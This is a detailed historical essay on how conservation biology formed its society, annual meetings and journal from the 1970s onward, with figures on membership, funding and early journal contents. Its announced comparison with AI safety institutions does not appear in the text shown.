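# How conservation biology built its society, journal and graduate programs in the 1980s, and how AI safety's institutions compare

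## Ecology, wildlife management and conservation before 1985

Conservation biology applies ecology, genetics and other sciences to preventing the loss of species and ecosystems. Naturalists worried about extinction long before preventing it became a profession, but the field took its present form only in the 1980s. A small group of ecologists and population geneticists, most of them American, founded the Society for Conservation Biology in 1985 and then a journal, and universities began to offer graduate programs. AI safety, meaning research on preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, is a younger field with its own conferences, workshops and fellowships. Their organizers face some of the same choices, such as whether to work within existing disciplines or form a separate one, and who should judge the work.

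Around 1975, before conservation biology had its own society or journal, the United States already had two professions that studied wild plants and animals: academic ecology and wildlife management. Each had a society, journals, university posts and a source of money, but neither treated the loss of species in general as its job.

### Two professions around 1975

Academic ecologists studied how organisms interact with each other and with their surroundings, including what limits a population and why one forest holds more species than another. They worked mostly in university departments of biology, botany or zoology, and government grants, above all from the National Science Foundation, paid for much of their research. Their main society, the Ecological Society of America, published the journals *Ecology* and *Ecological Monographs*. Its membership grew from 1,364 in 1956 to more than 3,000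 by 1965 (Miyanishi, *ESA's Fifth Decade*, 2015) and 5,148 in 1974 (Miyanishi, *ESA's Sixth Decade (1966–1975)*, 2015), but volunteers still ran most of it. In 1973 the treasurer estimated that a Washington office with a small staff would cost $75,000 to $100,000 a year, and at the end of 1975 the society still had none.

The society had once worked to protect natural areas, and in 1917 it set up a committee for this under Victor Shelford, its first president. According to *Preservation for Science* (2012), the committee lobbied to make Glacier Bay in Alaska a national monument. Dexter (1978), in *History of the Ecologists' Union*, reported that by 1943 some members thought the society should confine itself to research. Shelford sent out a questionnaire, and a vast majority of those who answered wanted the society to go on protecting land. Members debated the question at a meeting in the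 fall of 1944. A year later, however, they voted by mail to let the society give other bodies information and advice but take no direct action itself. Shelford then organized a separate group, the Ecologists' Union, which renamed itself the Nature Conservancy in 1950 and soon became the leading national organization for protecting natural areas.

The ecologists who wanted to act had left the society to do so elsewhere, and the society had a by-law against lobbying. In the 1960s its members again considered whether it should take part in public affairs. Eugene Odum, as president in 1966, wanted it to offer at least advisory guidelines on environmental problems, and the next year it revived its public affairs committee with a budget of $3,000. According to Miyanishi, one member felt the need to explain in the society's bulletin why policy makers turned to environmental engineers more than to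 ecologists.

Wildlife management was more practical. The National Park Service's 1937 article *Wildlife and Wildlife Management* defined it as a scientific attempt to make land produce "a sustained supply of wildlife for recreational use." The profession had organized itself in the 1930s. The Boone and Crockett Club, a hunters' conservation organization, credits its member J. N. "Ding" Darling with creating, in 1935, the Cooperative Wildlife Research Units, which trained graduate students to solve management agencies' practical problems. Practitioners meeting in St. Louis formed The Wildlife Society on February 28, 1937, according to the society's *TWS Celebrates 80 Years of Science and Conservation*. Full membership required professional work in the field plus either a degree from a school the society approved or equivalent knowledge. *The Journal of Wildlife Management* followed soon after.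 A student could thus go from a specialized university program to a state or federal agency and publish in the profession's own journal along the way, a clearer path than ecology offered.

The subject matter of the two professions overlapped a great deal. The Wildlife Society's *A Stand on Issues Important to Wildlife Conservation* (1988) called ecology the wildlife profession's primary scientific discipline. The two professions differed mostly in who employed and funded them.

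Hunters and anglers paid for most state wildlife management. In an October 1975 talk, *A New Dimension for Funding Conservation Programs*, Laurence Jahn and James Trefethen of the Wildlife Management Institute, a private conservation organization, reported that state fish and wildlife agencies got 77 percent of their income from hunters and anglers, through license fees and taxes on their equipment, and 4 percent from general state funds. In 1974–75, 36 states and one territory together spent almost $3.5 million on endangered species and "nongame" species, those not hunted or fished, an average of less than $100,000 each. The institute thought the states needed another $40 million a year just to begin this work. Federal wildlife spending was similarly skewed. Russell Train, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, complained in 1976 that 97 percent of it went to less than 3 percent of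 species (quoted in Van Orden, *Fish and Wildlife Conservation Act of 1980*).

These numbers somewhat overstate the neglect, because land that agencies bought for ducks and deer also sheltered many other species. The 38.5 million acres that states acquired for wildlife between 1937 and 1972 supported 162 species of nongame birds. But this benefit was incidental, and there was little money for a state biologist who wanted to work on a salamander.

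Student interest seems to have grown faster than funding. Of the 98 colleges and universities that answered the institute's survey, nearly half were covering nongame species more in existing courses, and 12 already had special courses. Thirty-eight schools reported a total of 367 thesis projects under way on nongame fish and wildlife, compared with an average of about 70 a year over the previous decade, though the two counts may not measure quite the same thing. Jahn and Trefethen told fish and wildlife administrators that if their profession did not respond to the new demand, "the public will look elsewhere for leadership."

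Wildlife managers did try to find money for nongame work. Jahn and Trefethen wanted a tax on goods such as tents, binoculars and bird feeders, like the taxes hunters already paid. Congress passed a nongame law in 1980, but an 11 percent tax on birdseed and feeders was dropped from the bill, and the law relied on general revenue instead. Van Orden notes that Congress had still not funded it by 1988, and the first appropriation to the states came in 2001. Wildlife managers had the best claim to nongame work, but they had no secure federal funds for it throughout the period when conservation biologists were organizing.

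### The laws of the 1970s

Meanwhile, federal law was increasing the demand for biologists' advice. Curt Meine lists the statutes in *Conservation Biology for All* (Sodhi and Ehrlich 2010). The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required federal agencies to analyze the environmental effects of their decisions. Laws on marine mammals and clean water followed in 1972, and laws on national forests and other federal land in 1974 and 1976. International treaties on trade in endangered species and on wetlands came into force in 1975.

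The Endangered Species Act of 1973 mattered most. According to Meine, it called for an unprecedented degree of scientific involvement in identifying threatened species, protecting them and helping them recover. Listing a species requires judging whether it is in danger of extinction, protecting it requires knowing what habitat it needs, and declaring it recovered requires knowing how many individuals are enough. In 1973, biologists had not yet agreed on how many were enough. The act also covered plants and invertebrates, which wildlife managers had little reason to know much about.

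The act was partly a threat to state agencies, which had to expand their programs to keep authority over some of their own wildlife. It was also badly underfunded, but it remained in force. By 1985 government agencies and private organizations were asking biologists where to put national parks and how large to make them, what minimum conditions would keep a given species alive, and what to do about introduced species. *What is Conservation Biology?* (Soulé, 1985) lists these questions. Michael Soulé was a population geneticist and the new field's chief organizer.

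### Theory, and earlier claims to the name

The founders brought two bodies of theory to these questions. Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson developed the first, island biogeography, in the 1960s. In their theory, the number of species on an island settles where the rate at which new species arrive equals the rate at which resident species die out. That number is higher on large islands and on islands near a mainland. A nature reserve surrounded by farms is similarly isolated, so Soulé concluded that reserves would inevitably lose species and that few replacements would arrive from outside without human help.

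The other was the genetics of small populations, in which relatives mate more often and gene variants are more easily lost by chance. Genetic variation, measured as the share of genes at which an individual carries two different variants, falls on average by a fraction 1/(2N) each generation, where N is the "effective" population size, roughly the number of animals that breed. The loss is 1 percent per generation at N = 50 and 5 percent at N = 10. Soulé's rule of thumb was that inbreeding does chronic harm at effective sizes below 50 to 100. He also estimated that, genetics aside, random runs of deaths and failed births make extinction steeply more likely once a population falls below a threshold somewhere between 10 and 30 individuals.

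The theory was appealing because wildlife managers knew a great deal about a few species, one at a time, while the theory offered at least a rough number for a species that nobody had studied. It was less clear how far to trust that number. Soulé said the field's working principles rested "partly on evidence, partly on theory, and partly on intuition." He also conceded that several small reserves can hold as many species as one large one if animals and plants can move between them, though species die out faster in small sites.

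Conservation biology's ambition and name both predated the 1980s. In a 1937 study of pheasant nests, published in the first volume of *The Journal of Wildlife Management*, Paul Errington and Frederick Hamerstrom described their own profession, wildlife management, as "the new and growing field of conservation biology" (Gawlik 1992, *Conservation Biology and the Evolution of a Land Ethic*). The National Park Service article, also from 1937, listed professional solidarity "among conservation biologists" as one of The Wildlife Society's aims.

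Hamerstrom later did work that would pass for conservation biology today. In the 1950s he and his wife Frances studied the greater prairie chicken, a grouse that was losing its habitat in Wisconsin. They found that the birds had too little cover for nesting and raising chicks, but could meet some of their other needs on ordinary farmland. The plan they published with a colleague in 1957 therefore proposed many small grassland reserves scattered among the farms rather than one large reserve. Both Hamerstroms had been students of Aldo Leopold, the forester and writer who had argued that species without economic value also belonged to the living community and were entitled to continue. Others in wildlife work took up the theme, and by 1974 Joseph Hickey was telling wildlife ecologists and managers to concern themselves with "all living things."

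A journal called *Biological Conservation* began publication in England in the late 1960s, and in 1970 David Ehrenfeld, whose background was in medicine and physiological ecology, published a textbook with the same title. According to Meine's chapter in Sodhi and Ehrlich, Ehrenfeld wrote in the preface that biologists were "beginning to forge a discipline" where biology meets the social sciences and humanities. The discipline took another fifteen years to form. In 1970, a reader who wanted to become a conservation biologist had no professional society to join and would probably have had to train in another field.

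### Boundary work and the "crisis discipline"

The sociology of science partly explains why a journal and a textbook might not be enough. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) used the term "boundary-work" for scientists' public efforts to pick out certain characteristics of science and use them to draw a social line between their own work and some rival activity outside science. Gieryn expected to find boundary-work when a profession wants to expand into territory that others claim, keep authority and resources to itself, or protect its independence.

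One of Gieryn's cases is phrenology, the attempt to read character from the shape of the skull, which George Combe promoted as a science in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. The city's anatomists denied that it was a science, and their view prevailed. As a result, Combe failed to get a university chair and could not form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the Edinburgh School of Arts, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely discussed their questions.

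All of Gieryn's cases set science against something outside it. He thought the same habit probably operates between disciplines within science, but did not demonstrate it. He did quote the historian Robert Kohler, who called disciplines "political institutions" that mark out territory and "structure claims on resources." American ecologists in the 1970s fit the description well enough. Frank Egler complained in 1972 that environmentalists and engineers were calling themselves ecologists, and wanted the Ecological Society of America to certify genuine ecologists. That year its council reaffirmed a decision to let 50 ecologists use the title "Certified Professional Ecologist," so that nobody else could take it first. Another member called the idea "elitist and arrogant." The society adopted a code of ethics in 1975, by a margin of nine to one, and left certification unresolved.

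A new field has to get four things from neighbors like these: jobs, students, research money and referees. It needs jobs because people who cannot earn a living in a subject will return to the one that pays them. It needs students to continue the work after its founders. Research money was available in the early 1980s, when about $1 billion of federal tax revenue a year went to basic science in American universities, but nearly all of it went through channels that older disciplines already knew how to use. The field also needs its own referees, the experts whom editors and funders ask to judge work. If every referee is a theoretical ecologist or a game manager, a paper on the minimum population of a rare butterfly may seem too applied to the ecologist and irrelevant to the game manager.

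In his 1985 article, Soulé distinguished conservation biology from its neighboring fields. He wrote that it differs from ecology in often being a "crisis discipline," one in which people must act before they know all the facts, and that it is to ecology as surgery is to physiology. His example was western New Guinea, where logging and settlement were moving so quickly that the Indonesian government set out to create a system of national parks. When the parks were recommended, no biologist had visited two of the largest proposed areas, but they seemed likely to hold species found nowhere else, and reconnaissance later confirmed that they did. The park boundaries date from 1981, and by 1985 development had ruled out all but minor changes to them. An ecologist who waited for good data might have made the recommendation too late. Calling the field a crisis discipline therefore also meant judging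 recommendations by a different standard, since one that a referee might call unproven could still be the right one to make in time.

Soulé argued that wildlife management, forestry and fisheries mostly served economic and recreational ends and dealt with a small number of valuable species, whereas conservation biology was concerned with whole communities over the long run. But he acknowledged that the fields overlapped a good deal and that the difference was already beginning to disappear. He presented conservation biology as a complement that could supply some of the theory managers lacked.

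## The conferences of 1978 and 1985 and the founding of the Society

Conservation biology's institutions began with a book about genetics. In 1974 Soulé spent a sabbatical in Australia and visited the plant geneticist Otto Frankel, who suggested that they collaborate on a book about genetics and conservation. Most biologists had neglected the subject, and according to Meine's chapter in Sodhi and Ehrlich some denigrated it. The book, *Conservation and Evolution*, appeared in 1981, but by about 1976 Soulé had adopted the term "conservation biology" for his attempts to bring the two fields together. Working on the book also led him to organize a conference.

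### San Diego, 1978

The conference took place from September 6 to 9, 1978, at the University of California, San Diego, where Soulé then worked. He expected 50 to 70 people, all invited, according to a UC San Diego press release from the month before, *Michael Soule organized International Conference on Research in Conservation Biology* (1978). Talks were planned for the first half of each day, with discussions and workshops in the second half. Paul Ehrlich of Stanford, who had supervised Soulé's doctorate, was to give the keynote speech at a banquet at the San Diego Wild Animal Park.

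The university named four other speakers: Jared Diamond of UCLA; Thomas Lovejoy, who directed programs at the World Wildlife Fund; William Conway, director of the New York Zoo; and Kurt Benirschke, a professor of pathology who also ran research at the San Diego Zoo. None of the named speakers worked for a state or federal wildlife agency, although those agencies employed most of the people who managed wild animals in the United States. The full guest list may have been broader, but zoos seem to have mattered more to Soulé's plans than game departments did. Zoos also had a practical reason to take part, because they usually breed rare species from very few animals and so encounter inbreeding early.

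The three announced topics were captive breeding, designing and managing nature reserves, and managing the population of a single species so that it stays healthy and can keep evolving.

Soulé also gave two broader goals. He wanted biologists, especially population biologists, to see conservation as "an area overdue for the application of existing theory and technology." And he wanted to show that population genetics and ecology had complementary roles, since few people had yet thought much about what he called "conservation genetics." These aims were modest, in that Soulé was asking an existing group of scientists to take up a new problem, mostly with theory they already had, and he did not mention a new profession.

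To outsiders, the meeting looked like "an odd assortment of academics, zoo-keepers, and wildlife conservationists," according to a 1992 account that Meine quotes. Meine writes that it was more personal for the participants, because many had recently changed their minds about what their careers were for.

Soulé and Bruce Wilcox edited the proceedings, which came out in 1980 as *Conservation Biology: An Evolutionary-Ecological Perspective*. In the opening chapter they called conservation biology "a mission-oriented discipline comprising both pure and applied science." This was a bolder claim than Soulé had made in the press release two years earlier, when the organizers were asking population biologists for help.

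For several years, however, the discipline consisted mainly of books and meetings. Meine credits the 1978 conference and its proceedings with starting a series of both that defined the field for its growing number of participants. A second conference under the same name did not take place until 1985. Part of the reason for the delay may be that Soulé gave up his full-time post at the University of California to enter a Buddhist monastery and only later returned to academic life, in Michigan.

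### Ann Arbor, 1985

Stuart Pimm, an ecologist who now holds a chair in conservation at Duke University, was one of the people Soulé recruited for the second conference. In *The Soul(é) of Conservation*, Pimm recalls a phone call from a stranger who gave his name, said he had "had a chequered career," and wanted to invite him to a meeting. Soulé quickly added that he had studied under Ehrlich and that he and Pimm had colleagues in common. He also mentioned the monastery. When Pimm asked what the meeting was about, Soulé said conservation, and Pimm asked what that was. Soulé replied, "Well, whatever it is, you are doing it!"

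Pimm wrote this about thirty years later, as a friend and admirer, and may well have polished the dialogue, but the method of recruitment is believable. Soulé offered a name for work that Pimm was already doing, and Pimm says he has used the name ever since. Soulé did not ask him to change his research, pass a test or leave ecology, so joining was easy. The drawback was that Soulé found people through his own acquaintances, most of whom were academics, so a biologist who managed deer for a state agency was less likely to get a call.

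The conference took place at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor in May 1985. The first speaker was the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, an unusual choice for a meeting of biologists. Pimm connects the choice with Soulé's interest in the ethics of conservation. Government agencies had at least entered the discussion by then. The Ann Arbor News story on the conference, *Can We Avert A 'Biological Holocaust'?*, mentioned the U.S. Forest Service, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and Michigan's Department of Natural Resources, though this does not prove that any of them sent anyone.

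The participants voted to found the Society for Conservation Biology at the end of the conference. Soulé wrote two years later, in the first issue of the field's journal, that the Society "originated about 5 p.m. on May 8, 1985." The passage appears in the Society's *History of the Society*. During the conference, Diamond and Peter Brussard, one of the first biologists to study threatened species with molecular data, had each chaired a committee on whether the field needed a society and a journal. After they reported back, someone made an informal motion to organize a society, and the participants approved it by acclamation and left Soulé to work out the rest.

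This sounds more spontaneous than it was. Meine notes that the organizers had formed the two committees before the conference began, so they had already framed the question and assigned people to answer it. The voters were also sympathetic, since they had come to a conference on conservation biology, many of them probably at Soulé's urging. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how ecologists or wildlife managers in general would have voted.

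### Why not a section of an existing society?

Large scientific societies often have sections, subgroups with their own officers and sessions at the annual meeting. A conservation section of the Ecological Society of America would have been cheaper to set up than a new society and could have reached several thousand ecologists from the start. The Wildlife Society was another possible host, with close ties to the agencies that would have to carry out any recommendations.

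Neither the Ecological Society of America nor The Wildlife Society suited the new field well. The Ecological Society had given up direct action to protect land in 1945, so a mission-driven group within it would have been reopening an argument its side had already lost. The Wildlife Society had originally reserved full membership for trained wildlife professionals, which would have been awkward for a zoo pathologist or a philosopher. The new society was more open, at least in its later rules. The bylaws of the Society for Conservation Biology (2017) opened membership to "any person throughout the world" and allowed any member who paid dues to vote and run for office.

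The founders themselves mostly gave a different reason, which was that the problem did not belong to any one discipline. The Society for Conservation Biology's *SCB Remembers Peter Brussard* describes the question before the 1985 committees as the need for a "multidisciplinary, mission-oriented professional society." Pimm thinks that conservation could easily have become an offshoot of ecology or of population genetics, and credits Soulé with preventing it. The risk was real, because population genetics was Soulé's own subject, and Michael Gilpin, another early member of the circle, once remarked that it supplied the only theory conservation had.

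Pimm uses Soulé's survey of the canyons around San Diego, where housing had isolated patches of wild land, to show why one discipline was not enough. Soulé wanted to know which species would disappear from an isolated canyon, why, and what would happen to the remaining species. Population genetics could help explain why a small population was in trouble, but it was much less useful for explaining how the loss of one species affects the rest of a community.

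This is a good argument for working with people in other fields, but it does not quite show the need for a new society. Scientists from different disciplines often collaborate without founding one. For a long time the Society was also less interdisciplinary than its founders had hoped. Soulé described it in 1987 as a response by professionals, "mostly biological and social scientists, managers and administrators," yet it had no working group for social scientists until 2003. When David Bray of Florida International University reviewed that group five years later, he concluded that it was letting the Society fulfill "a long-held but mostly unrealized vision of disciplinary integration." The Society for Conservation Biology's *Annual Report 2008* rightly quotes this as praise for the working group, but "mostly unrealized" also implies that the Society had largely failed to integrate the disciplines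 in its first two decades.

Control was probably at least as important at the start. A section has to share its host's journals, officers and priorities, while a separate society can choose its own editor and referees, decide what counts as a good paper, and take a position on a dam or a forest plan without asking a council of people who study something else. The founders did not put it so bluntly in their statements, but they discussed a society and a journal together from the beginning, and a section would have found it much harder to get its own journal.

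Independence also meant competing with related societies for members' time and money, and the competition lasted. *Key Research Findings and Recommendations* (Susi, Bronaugh and Bramer 2015) reported on a survey the Society had commissioned from a consulting firm, which drew about 2,500 responses from current members, former members and others in the field. Seventy percent of respondents also turned to other scientific or environmental societies for information and resources. The main competitors they named included the Ecological Society of America and The Wildlife Society. Eighty-two percent agreed that the Society filled a niche or a need, but only 46 percent thought it effective at bridging the gap between research and management, and 15 percent said they turned to it for help with everyday problems at work. The sample leaned toward people already involved with the Society, so outsiders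 might have been harsher.

### From a vote to an organization

Turning the motion into a legal body took about a year. The Board of Governors met in Washington on March 20, 1986, with Soulé as president and Brussard as secretary-treasurer. On April 8 the Society filed articles of incorporation in California. At the same time it drafted bylaws, which members have since amended many times by vote. The Internal Revenue Service soon granted it nonprofit status. One of the Society's first acts was to appoint David Ehrenfeld editor of its journal. That September the National Academy of Sciences and the Smithsonian Institution held a National Forum on BioDiversity. They had planned it independently of the Society, but it brought the same concerns to a much larger audience.

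The first annual meeting ran from June 23 to 26, 1987, at Montana State University in Bozeman. Brussard, who taught there at one stage of his career, chaired the organizing committee. More than 200 people came, compared with the 50 to 70 Soulé had expected in San Diego nine years earlier. There were symposia on disease, conservation genetics, "edge effects" (the changes that occur where one habitat borders another), and how to train the next generation of conservationists.

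The second meeting was held over a week in August 1988 in Davis, California. Jacobson and Bishop reported on it for an environmental journal in *Second Annual Meeting of the Society for Conservation Biology* (1988). Both worked in a department of wildlife and range sciences at the University of Florida, so at least some people from the older profession were taking part by then.

The Society for Conservation Biology started giving awards in 1987, and its choices suggest whom it wanted as allies. The first recipients included Ehrlich and the New York Zoological Society. An interagency government team that worked on grizzly bears received an award in 1988, and The Wildlife Society received one in 1992.

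The Society's own history contains no figures for dues, membership or income in these early years. The organization clearly depended on a few people doing several jobs. Brussard kept the records and accounts, ran the first meeting, served for several years on the journal's board of editors, and was president from 1993 to 1995. Ehrenfeld later said Brussard had steered the journal through "the crises that afflict every startup enterprise." Meine, who joined the board in the 1990s, remembered its members as "a strong-minded, upstart bunch" and Brussard as the experienced elder who kept them on track.

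### Staff, money and a wider program

The Society had no executive office until 2001, though board members had discussed hiring a director, opening a policy office in Washington, or both, for more than a decade. They held their first formal planning session in Santa Barbara in February 1999 and drew up a three-year plan. Its main items included a magazine for people who practiced conservation rather than studied it, and a set of regional sections. The magazine appeared in the spring of 2000. The same year the board approved seven sections, one for marine conservation and six for parts of the world. In June 2000 the board resolved to set up an office, which opened in Arlington, Virginia, on October 1, 2001, with Alan Thornhill as the first executive director.

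The Society for Conservation Biology did not open a policy office until January 2007. This caution is a little surprising, given that its founder had called conservation biology a crisis discipline. The Society's *Annual Report 2006* described the previous twenty years as a time of "anxious preparation and debate" about how to enter an unfamiliar arena. The delay was partly due to the wait for outside funding. The founders had avoided the by-law that kept the Ecological Society of America from lobbying, but the Society still needed staff and agreement among its members to work regularly on legislation.

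By 2006 the board included members who represented universities, government agencies, private conservation organizations, zoos and museums, the social sciences and the humanities. This gave zoo staff and agency biologists representation that they might not have won in open elections, where academics could outvote them. Other board members represented the regional sections and the local chapters, most of which were student groups at universities. The number of chapters grew from 12 in 2003 to 29 in 2006 and 39 in 2010.

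In June 2005 the Society also took over a fellowship program that David H. Smith, founder of the Cedar Tree Foundation, had set up in 1998 with a grant to the Nature Conservancy. The Conservancy ran it for six years and supported 34 fellows. Each fellow gets two years of postdoctoral support and two mentors, an academic scientist and a conservation practitioner. By 2010 the program had supported 54 people. Though small, the program let the Society pay young scientists to do applied work, which it could not do through a journal or an annual meeting.

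In 2008 publications brought in $1.15 million of the Society's $2.79 million in revenue. Its treasurer, David Johns, said the Society was financially sound in large part because of the strength of its journal. Projects brought in another $1.44 million, and supporters that year included the Hewlett, Packard, MacArthur and Moore foundations. The Society also put much of its cash into an office building in Washington, just as the financial crisis was cutting the value of its investments, and ended the year with a deficit of about $404,000. Johns attributed most of the deficit to the timing of grants and payments, and the rest to deliberate spending on programs that did not cover their costs every year.

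Meetings grew as well. About 1,700 people attended the 2006 meeting in San Jose, California, and a separate European congress in Hungary that summer drew more than 1,000. Attendance fell to 1,190 in Chattanooga, Tennessee, in 2008, then recovered to 1,681 in Edmonton, Canada, in 2010. The Society calculated in 2006 that flights to its annual meeting accounted for more than 95 percent of its contribution to global warming. Running the executive office for a year produced about 2 percent as much carbon as the meeting did. The board voted to offset the emissions, with the support of most of the nearly 350 participants who answered a poll. After 2011 the Society held its global congress every other year, partly to reduce flying.

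### Has the membership shrunk?

The Society's published membership figures rise steeply and then fall. In the strategic plan that its board approved in July 2005, the Society for Conservation Biology (2005) claimed over 9,000 members in 120 countries. A year later it reported more than 12,000 in over 140 countries. The Society's *A Globalized Approach* gives the current figure as "more than 4,000 members worldwide." Taken at face value, these figures show that membership has fallen by about two-thirds since 2006.

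But the figures probably do not count the same kind of member. In 2006 only 3,939 individuals subscribed to the journal, 2,933 of them in the United States, and the other copies went to institutions. The magazine had 8,060 individual subscribers. Together that makes 11,999, which is close to the membership that the Society announced that year. This could be a coincidence, or the Society may have counted everyone who took either publication as a member, and counted people who took both twice. The magazine has since become *Anthropocene*, which the University of Washington publishes. Losing it could have reduced the Society's membership count by thousands even if no conservation biologists resigned.

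Free memberships also complicate the comparison. In 2006 the Nature Conservancy was sponsoring hundreds of members in developing countries, and by 2008 the Society was offering free membership to 2,500 conservationists there, many of whom had no other access to scientific journals. They were members in a meaningful sense, and reaching them was one of the Society's better ideas, but their numbers depended more on sponsors and policy than on how many people were willing to pay. The membership categories have also changed, and the bylaws the Society for Conservation Biology (2023) adopted distinguish associate from full members.

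The Society for Conservation Biology's *Leading in a changing world* (2010) says that membership nearly tripled while Thornhill was director, from 2001 to 2009. If the total was still around 12,000 in 2009, it must have been a little over 4,000 in 2001, roughly what it is now. The consultants sent the 2015 survey to about 8,800 people, including former members and conference participants who had never joined. Assuming they tried to reach all the current members, there were well under 8,800 of them by then.

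So membership has very likely fallen since its peak, and much of the fall had probably happened by 2015. It is much less clear how many committed, paying members the Society lost, and the number could be small. Only 5 percent of members in the survey were dissatisfied and three-quarters planned to renew, so the survey gives no sign that members were leaving in disgust. Students and members in Europe were less likely than others to expect to renew. Students had been one of the fastest-growing groups in 2006, so some of the growth in the 2000s may have come from people who were never likely to stay long.

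### The reorganization since 2020

Soulé died in June 2020, at 84. The same year, the Society began a nine-month review of its governance. It hired a design firm, nRhythm, which surveyed members and interviewed the Society's staff and group leaders.

Geography was a large part of the problem. The Society had met on several continents and had long called itself global, but in 2015, 51 percent of those who answered the survey question about location lived in North America and only 5 percent in Africa. The regional sections depended on a central board and office for decisions and money. The Society's *Restructure Overview* compares this arrangement to a hub and spokes. The Society believed that longstanding problems like these had held back its growth and fairness. It wanted to gain members and to build capacity in the places with the most species to lose.

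The new structure divides the old board's work. A Regional Council of the presidents of six regions looks after members and local chapters. A Programs Council, drawn from the working groups and committees, sets the direction of the Society's scientific and policy work. The two councils are equally represented on a Global Network Board, which keeps the legal and financial responsibilities. Under the plan, the regions would also share revenue and costs with the center and manage membership to suit local conditions.

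Members approved the necessary bylaws in 2023. The vote, held at a special meeting, was unanimous and followed a month in which members could comment on the draft, according to the Society for Conservation Biology's *SCB Members Approve Revisions to the Society’s Bylaws*. As in Ann Arbor, agreement among those present is weaker evidence of what absent people thought.

The 2025 congress in Brisbane, Australia, was the first that a regional section and the global Society led jointly under the new model. Mwesi Mugerwa became president at about the same time, the first from the Africa region. In *SCB Transition*, written on leaving the presidency, Adams (2025) called the congress a key sign of success but allowed that it was "still early days for the new structure." The Society had also held many well-run congresses under the old structure. A harder test is whether the regions can recruit and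 keep members better than the central office did, and the membership figure of "more than 4,000" is too vague to show a modest change in either direction. The Society aimed to be well on its way to the new model by the end of 2026.

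## The journal Conservation Biology

The Society's journal has been steadier than its membership. *Conservation Biology* first appeared in May 1987, two years after the vote in Ann Arbor, and is still one of the most cited journals in its field.

A journal gives a new field academic credit and trained referees, which meetings cannot provide. Credit is the more basic of the two, because universities hire and promote people largely on their peer-reviewed papers. A committee of botanists and zoologists might not know how to judge a plan for a crane refuge, but it will recognize a refereed article about one. The editor also has to find a few people to judge each manuscript, and over the years these referees work out, partly by disagreeing, how much evidence a claim about extinction needs. Other researchers learn the standard from what the editor prints. Stanley Temple, president of the Society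 for Conservation Biology from 1991 to 1993, said that the field set the journal's scope but that the journal had also "played an influential role in defining conservation biology." The Society still displays the remark on the journal's web page.

Peter Brussard argued in a 1994 column, which the Society for Conservation Biology (2009) later reprinted in its newsletter, that peer review could help government agencies too. Joel Berger and Carol Cunningham had spent three years studying black rhinos in Namibia, where the government was cutting off the animals' horns as a conservation measure. They reported in *Science* that dehorned rhinos could not protect their young from predators. The government then froze their funds and did not renew their permits, and officials called the research "abusive and non-objective." Brussard replied that an agency without its own experts could first check whether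 a reputable journal had published the work, then look at the methods and at who had paid for the study. He added that unpublished projects were often not very good.

This rule suited academics better than agency biologists, whose employers mostly wanted reports and decisions. It was also a mild form of boundary work, though Brussard acknowledged that many good studies were still unpublished. Publication also did not protect Berger and Cunningham, whose paper had appeared in one of the world's most prestigious journals.

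### Ehrenfeld and the first issues

David Ehrenfeld, a professor at Rutgers University, edited the journal from its launch until 1993. According to the Schumacher Center for New Economics' *David Ehrenfeld*, he also wrote *The Arrogance of Humanism* (1978), which attacked the belief that reason and technology can solve every human problem. This was an unusual background for the editor of a scientific journal. Sudoc's *Conservation biology*, a record in the French university library catalog, lists Blackwell Scientific Publications of Boston as the publisher from 1987. A commercial publisher could print the journal and sell it to libraries, which would have been a lot of work for a society with no office.

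Ehrenfeld later wrote that conservation biology "is not defined by a discipline but by its goal" (quoted in Curt Meine's chapter in Sodhi and Ehrlich). The early issues fit this view. Readers can check their contents in *A Complete Bibliography of Publications in Conservation Biology* (Beebe 2022), which gives authors, titles and page numbers for every item from the 1980s.

The first issue had ten signed papers, which took up 72 of its roughly 90 pages. The longest, by the philosopher Arne Naess and Ivar Mysterud, was about the principles behind policies toward wolves. Others dealt with the recovery of the black-footed ferret, the breeding population of bison on a refuge in Oklahoma, and peasant farmers' role in conserving crops and wild plants. The issue also contained the Society's history, its articles and bylaws, and a page of its goals and objectives. Ehrenfeld printed the goals in ten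 of the first twelve issues. Many subscribers had probably never been to a meeting, so the journal was more or less all they saw of the Society.

Three more issues followed in August, October and December 1987. From March 1988 the journal settled into a regular quarterly schedule.

The Society for Conservation Biology's history page describes the first issue differently, as 25 papers from the 1985 conference. The number is wrong, since Beebe lists only 16 items, including the editorial, the bylaws and the book reviews. The conference did produce a collection of papers, but as a book, *Conservation Biology: The Science of Scarcity and Diversity*, which Soulé edited. Sinauer published it in 1986, according to SourceWatch's *Michael E. Soule*. Whoever wrote the history page probably confused the book with the first issue, since they share a main title and both go back to the meeting in Ann Arbor,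 and 25 would be a normal number of chapters for such a book. Some of the ten papers in the journal may still have started as conference talks.

Many of the early issues had a theme. In March 1988 Robert May introduced a group of papers on disease, which covered parasites, tsetse flies and infections in ferrets. The June issue had a group on fishes, the December issue had one on forest edges, and the September 1989 issue had a special section on the sea. Ehrenfeld also published editorials by other people, including the tropical ecologist Daniel Janzen and Hal Salwasser of the U.S. Forest Service in 1987.

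Ehrenfeld looked back on this period in "War and Peace and Conservation Biology," an essay the journal published in 2000. According to Meine, he described the young field as "controversy-rich," and the journal printed many of the controversies. In the first issue, Daniel Simberloff and James Cox examined the costs of corridors, the strips of habitat that connect reserves. Reed Noss replied in the second. James Quinn and Alan Hastings published a paper on extinction in subdivided habitats in October 1987. Michael Gilpin criticized it the following September, and their reply began on the next page. Stephen Brush's article on conserving the genetic variety of crops appeared in the same issue as Miguel Altieri's response to it, subtitled "a view from the South."

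In the first issue, Jared Diamond asked whether biologists should presume that a species nobody has seen for years survives until someone proves it extinct, or the reverse. The question bore directly on the idea of a crisis discipline. F. Wayne King answered in December 1988 with the precedent in international law. Both pieces were at most three pages long, and neither reported an experiment. An ecology journal might well not have published them, but people who compile lists of endangered species have to settle the question.

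### What the journal published, 1987–1989

Beebe's bibliography does not separate research articles from the rest, so this count treats signed pieces of at least four pages as research articles, except for editorials, letters and obituaries. It also leaves out a four-page essay by Janzen on national parks because it opened the June 1989 issue, where an editorial normally went. The remaining 101 articles are sorted by title below, with each counted once.

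| Main subject | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, habitat loss and fragmentation, reserve design | 9 | 9 | 8 | 26 |
| Status, habits or recovery of particular species or groups | 4 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| Policy, economic development, human use, ethics | 11 | 5 | 5 | 21 |
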